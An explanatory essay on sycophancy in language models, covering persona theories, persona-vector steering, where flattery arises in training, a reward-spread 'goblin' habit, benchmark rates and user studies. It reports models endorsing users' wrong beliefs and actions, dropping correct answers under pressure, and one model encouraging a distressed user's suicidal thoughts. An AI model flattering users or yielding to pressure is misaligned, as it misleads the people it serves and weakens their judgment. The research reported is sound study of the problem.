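A model trained only to predict text has already learned a great deal about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Training on novels, interviews and online arguments teaches it to do this for a vast range of characters, including flatterers.

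In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing one of these characters. A developer puts a description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would. They compare the model to an improvising performer because it never settles on one exact character. For example, when it has to pick an object in twenty questions, it doesn't choose one at the start. Someone who asks for the final answer again may get a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

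On this account, the character can appear to have goals, but the model that produces it has none. However, Shanahan and his co-authors were mainly describing models before post-training, and they warn that the distinction may not hold afterward.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. In their view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that answer. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code that users didn't request can also make it express a wish to harm people. The same training doesn't have this effect when users explicitly request insecure code, because the answer no longer suggests malice. Similarly, if the April update's training rewarded flattering replies, it may have strengthened a character who also endorses a user's anger and rash plans.

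Developers also shape the character on purpose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives several versions of one small model's reply to a question about where to buy steroids. All are refusals, but a sarcastic version includes a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a caring one gently suggests healthier options.

The two accounts differ on how stable the character is and how to talk about it. Shanahan and his co-authors argue that the role can shift throughout a conversation and that words like "belief" don't literally apply to a chatbot. Marks and colleagues expect a more stable character and recommend reasoning about its beliefs and goals much as one would about a character in a novel. They also leave open whether the model behind the character has goals of its own.

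Measurements of internal activity give some support to both. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles. The activity varied most with how closely a role resembled the ordinary assistant. The one model they could also examine before post-training already showed nearly the same pattern, which fits the idea that post-training selects from existing characters. But the models also drifted away from the assistant, especially when users were distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within the normal range reduced the harm.

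### Finding flattery inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in these numbers, which they called a *persona vector*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how to find one. A second model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for excessive agreement and flattery and the other for the opposite. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researchers subtract one average from the other:

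v = average activity in flattering answers − average activity in plain answers

Suppose the list has only two numbers, and they average (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in plain ones. The persona vector is the difference, (2, −1). To change the trait, researchers add the vector, multiplied by a number α, to the model's activity each time it produces a token. If the current activity is (2, 2), an α of 0.5 moves it toward flattery, to (3, 1.5), and an α of −0.5 moves it away, to (1, 2.5).

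As α increases, a model goes from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery, while negative values suppress the trait. Some research suggests that very large values weaken the effect. Developers can also get an early warning by measuring activity along the vector at the end of a user's prompt, which predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. They can check training examples for the same direction before using them.

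This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score because researchers change the activity and see the behavior change. Earlier work that Marks and colleagues cite also found an internal feature for sycophancy that was active when models read text in which people flattered one another. So the assistant's flattery seems to draw on something the model learned from human writing.

### When the flattery begins

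Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on the stage of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Before any post-training, the models already sided with the user's stated opinion on about 72% of questions with two possible answers. The next stage, in which a model imitates example answers, raised this to between 80% and 92%.

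Across three kinds of test, the models had at least 92% as much sycophancy before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

These results don't rule out the April update as a cause of ChatGPT's flattery. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their developers didn't train them on ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the update probably strengthened an existing tendency. OpenAI says its example answers come from people or from existing models, so a habit that one model learned from rewards could also reach the next model through those answers.

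OpenAI has traced one harmless habit that probably spread this way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, usually in metaphors. The main source was "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

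OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher. That signal applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. According to OpenAI, rewarded answers containing goblins became examples for later training, which made the word even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

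In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

### Errors that follow the user's opinion

Sycophancy can make an answer wrong, unlike a fondness for goblins. Suppose three people ask a completely sycophantic system when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The first says they think it was 1928, the second 1932 and the third 1936, and the system agrees with each of them. The average answer is 1932, which is correct, so across all users the errors look like scatter. But the first person will get 1928 however often they ask, so for that person the error is entirely bias.

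Another chatbot with the same tendency may well agree with the user too, so leaving the user's guess out of the question should help more. A researcher can also ask the same question with different opinions attached and see whether the answer changes to match them.

The direction of the error is predictable, but its size depends on the user. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' estimates with what the evidence justified. Sycophancy increased a model's error when the model had too much confidence in the user's belief, and usually reduced it, by accident, when the model had too little.

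How often models agree with false claims depends heavily on the test. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a user's wrong opinion overturned about a third of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B demonstrably knew. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which seven families of models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models plausible but false mathematical statements to prove. GPT-5, the strongest model in that test, was sycophantic in 28.5% of cases.

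More recent models also vary widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, and then a simulated user replied. To separate the user's influence from ordinary variation, the researchers also asked for a second answer without the reply. The next table gives the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for two kinds of reply:

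| | User confidently states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the verdict without stating one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |

A model's sensitivity to one kind of pressure barely predicted its sensitivity to the other, so a single sycophancy score can mislead. Claude Opus 5 was hardly swayed, but most of the other models were much easier to sway when they were unsure. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's repeated answers were most evenly split, the user's opinion raised its rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 percentage points.

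These stories have no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore added arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without recalculating. Counting only changed answers would make the two look equally sycophantic.

### What flattery does to users

People often ask chatbots to judge something they did, and nobody can look up the right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on such questions and found that they endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the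 wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

The Decoder describes one of the examples, in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of cans unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

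| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% and 62% higher with sycophantic replies | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

In the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after critical replies, but only 50% did after sycophantic ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

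The experiments found a difference between endorsement and criticism, but they had no neutral reply for comparison, so they don't show how much flattery influences someone who would otherwise have received no advice. Most of the results also concern what people said they would do rather than what they did.

Even a careful reasoner can go wrong if they mistake agreement for independent evidence. Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and believes that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, whatever the user thinks. If it agrees, the user should become

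(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

sure. But if the chatbot always agrees, its answer contains no information, and the user should still be only 60% sure.

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher, and were more willing to return to the chatbot that wrote them. Similarly, users in OpenAI's trial liked the update, and their ratings probably helped cause the problem.

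### A goal or a habit

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which makes it sound like a goal. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat flattery as a sign of implicit agency, but it could also be a habit. For example, training made ChatGPT mention goblins more often by rewarding those mentions, and we can explain this without supposing that ChatGPT wanted to use the word more.

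Several results are easier to explain if sycophancy is a habit than if it is a goal. The small models in the study by Yang and colleagues were already sycophantic before anyone rewarded them for pleasing people. If a model had a general drive for approval, yielding to a stated opinion should make it more likely to yield to a challenge too, but Huang and Zhang found almost no such relationship. In tests by Kocielnik and colleagues, a model's tendency to give in during one conversation didn't predict its behavior in a different setup. None of this rules out a goal, since a system could pursue approval clumsily or only in some situations.

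Persona vectors can't settle the question either. They show that researchers can turn flattery up or down, which would be possible in both cases.

Marks and colleagues describe a possibility between the two. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Continuing the user's text, the model chose the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model had usually given the two results about equal chances. This suggests the assistant's preferences can affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing, though Marks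 and colleagues don't think it shows whether the model has a goal of its own.

The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could give a model the records of a user who always rates praise badly and blunt criticism well, without telling it to be critical. A model that chose its answers to win approval would start to criticize, while one that flattered out of simple habit would continue to flatter. However, a model could also start to criticize because it had learned to match its tone to such records, without predicting the effect of its answers.

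The answer would matter to anyone trying to avoid flattery. If flattery is a habit triggered by a stated opinion, leaving the opinion out of the question should remove much of the problem. A system that pursued approval could look for other clues to what the user wanted to hear, such as memories of earlier chats. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but such memories could trigger a habit too.
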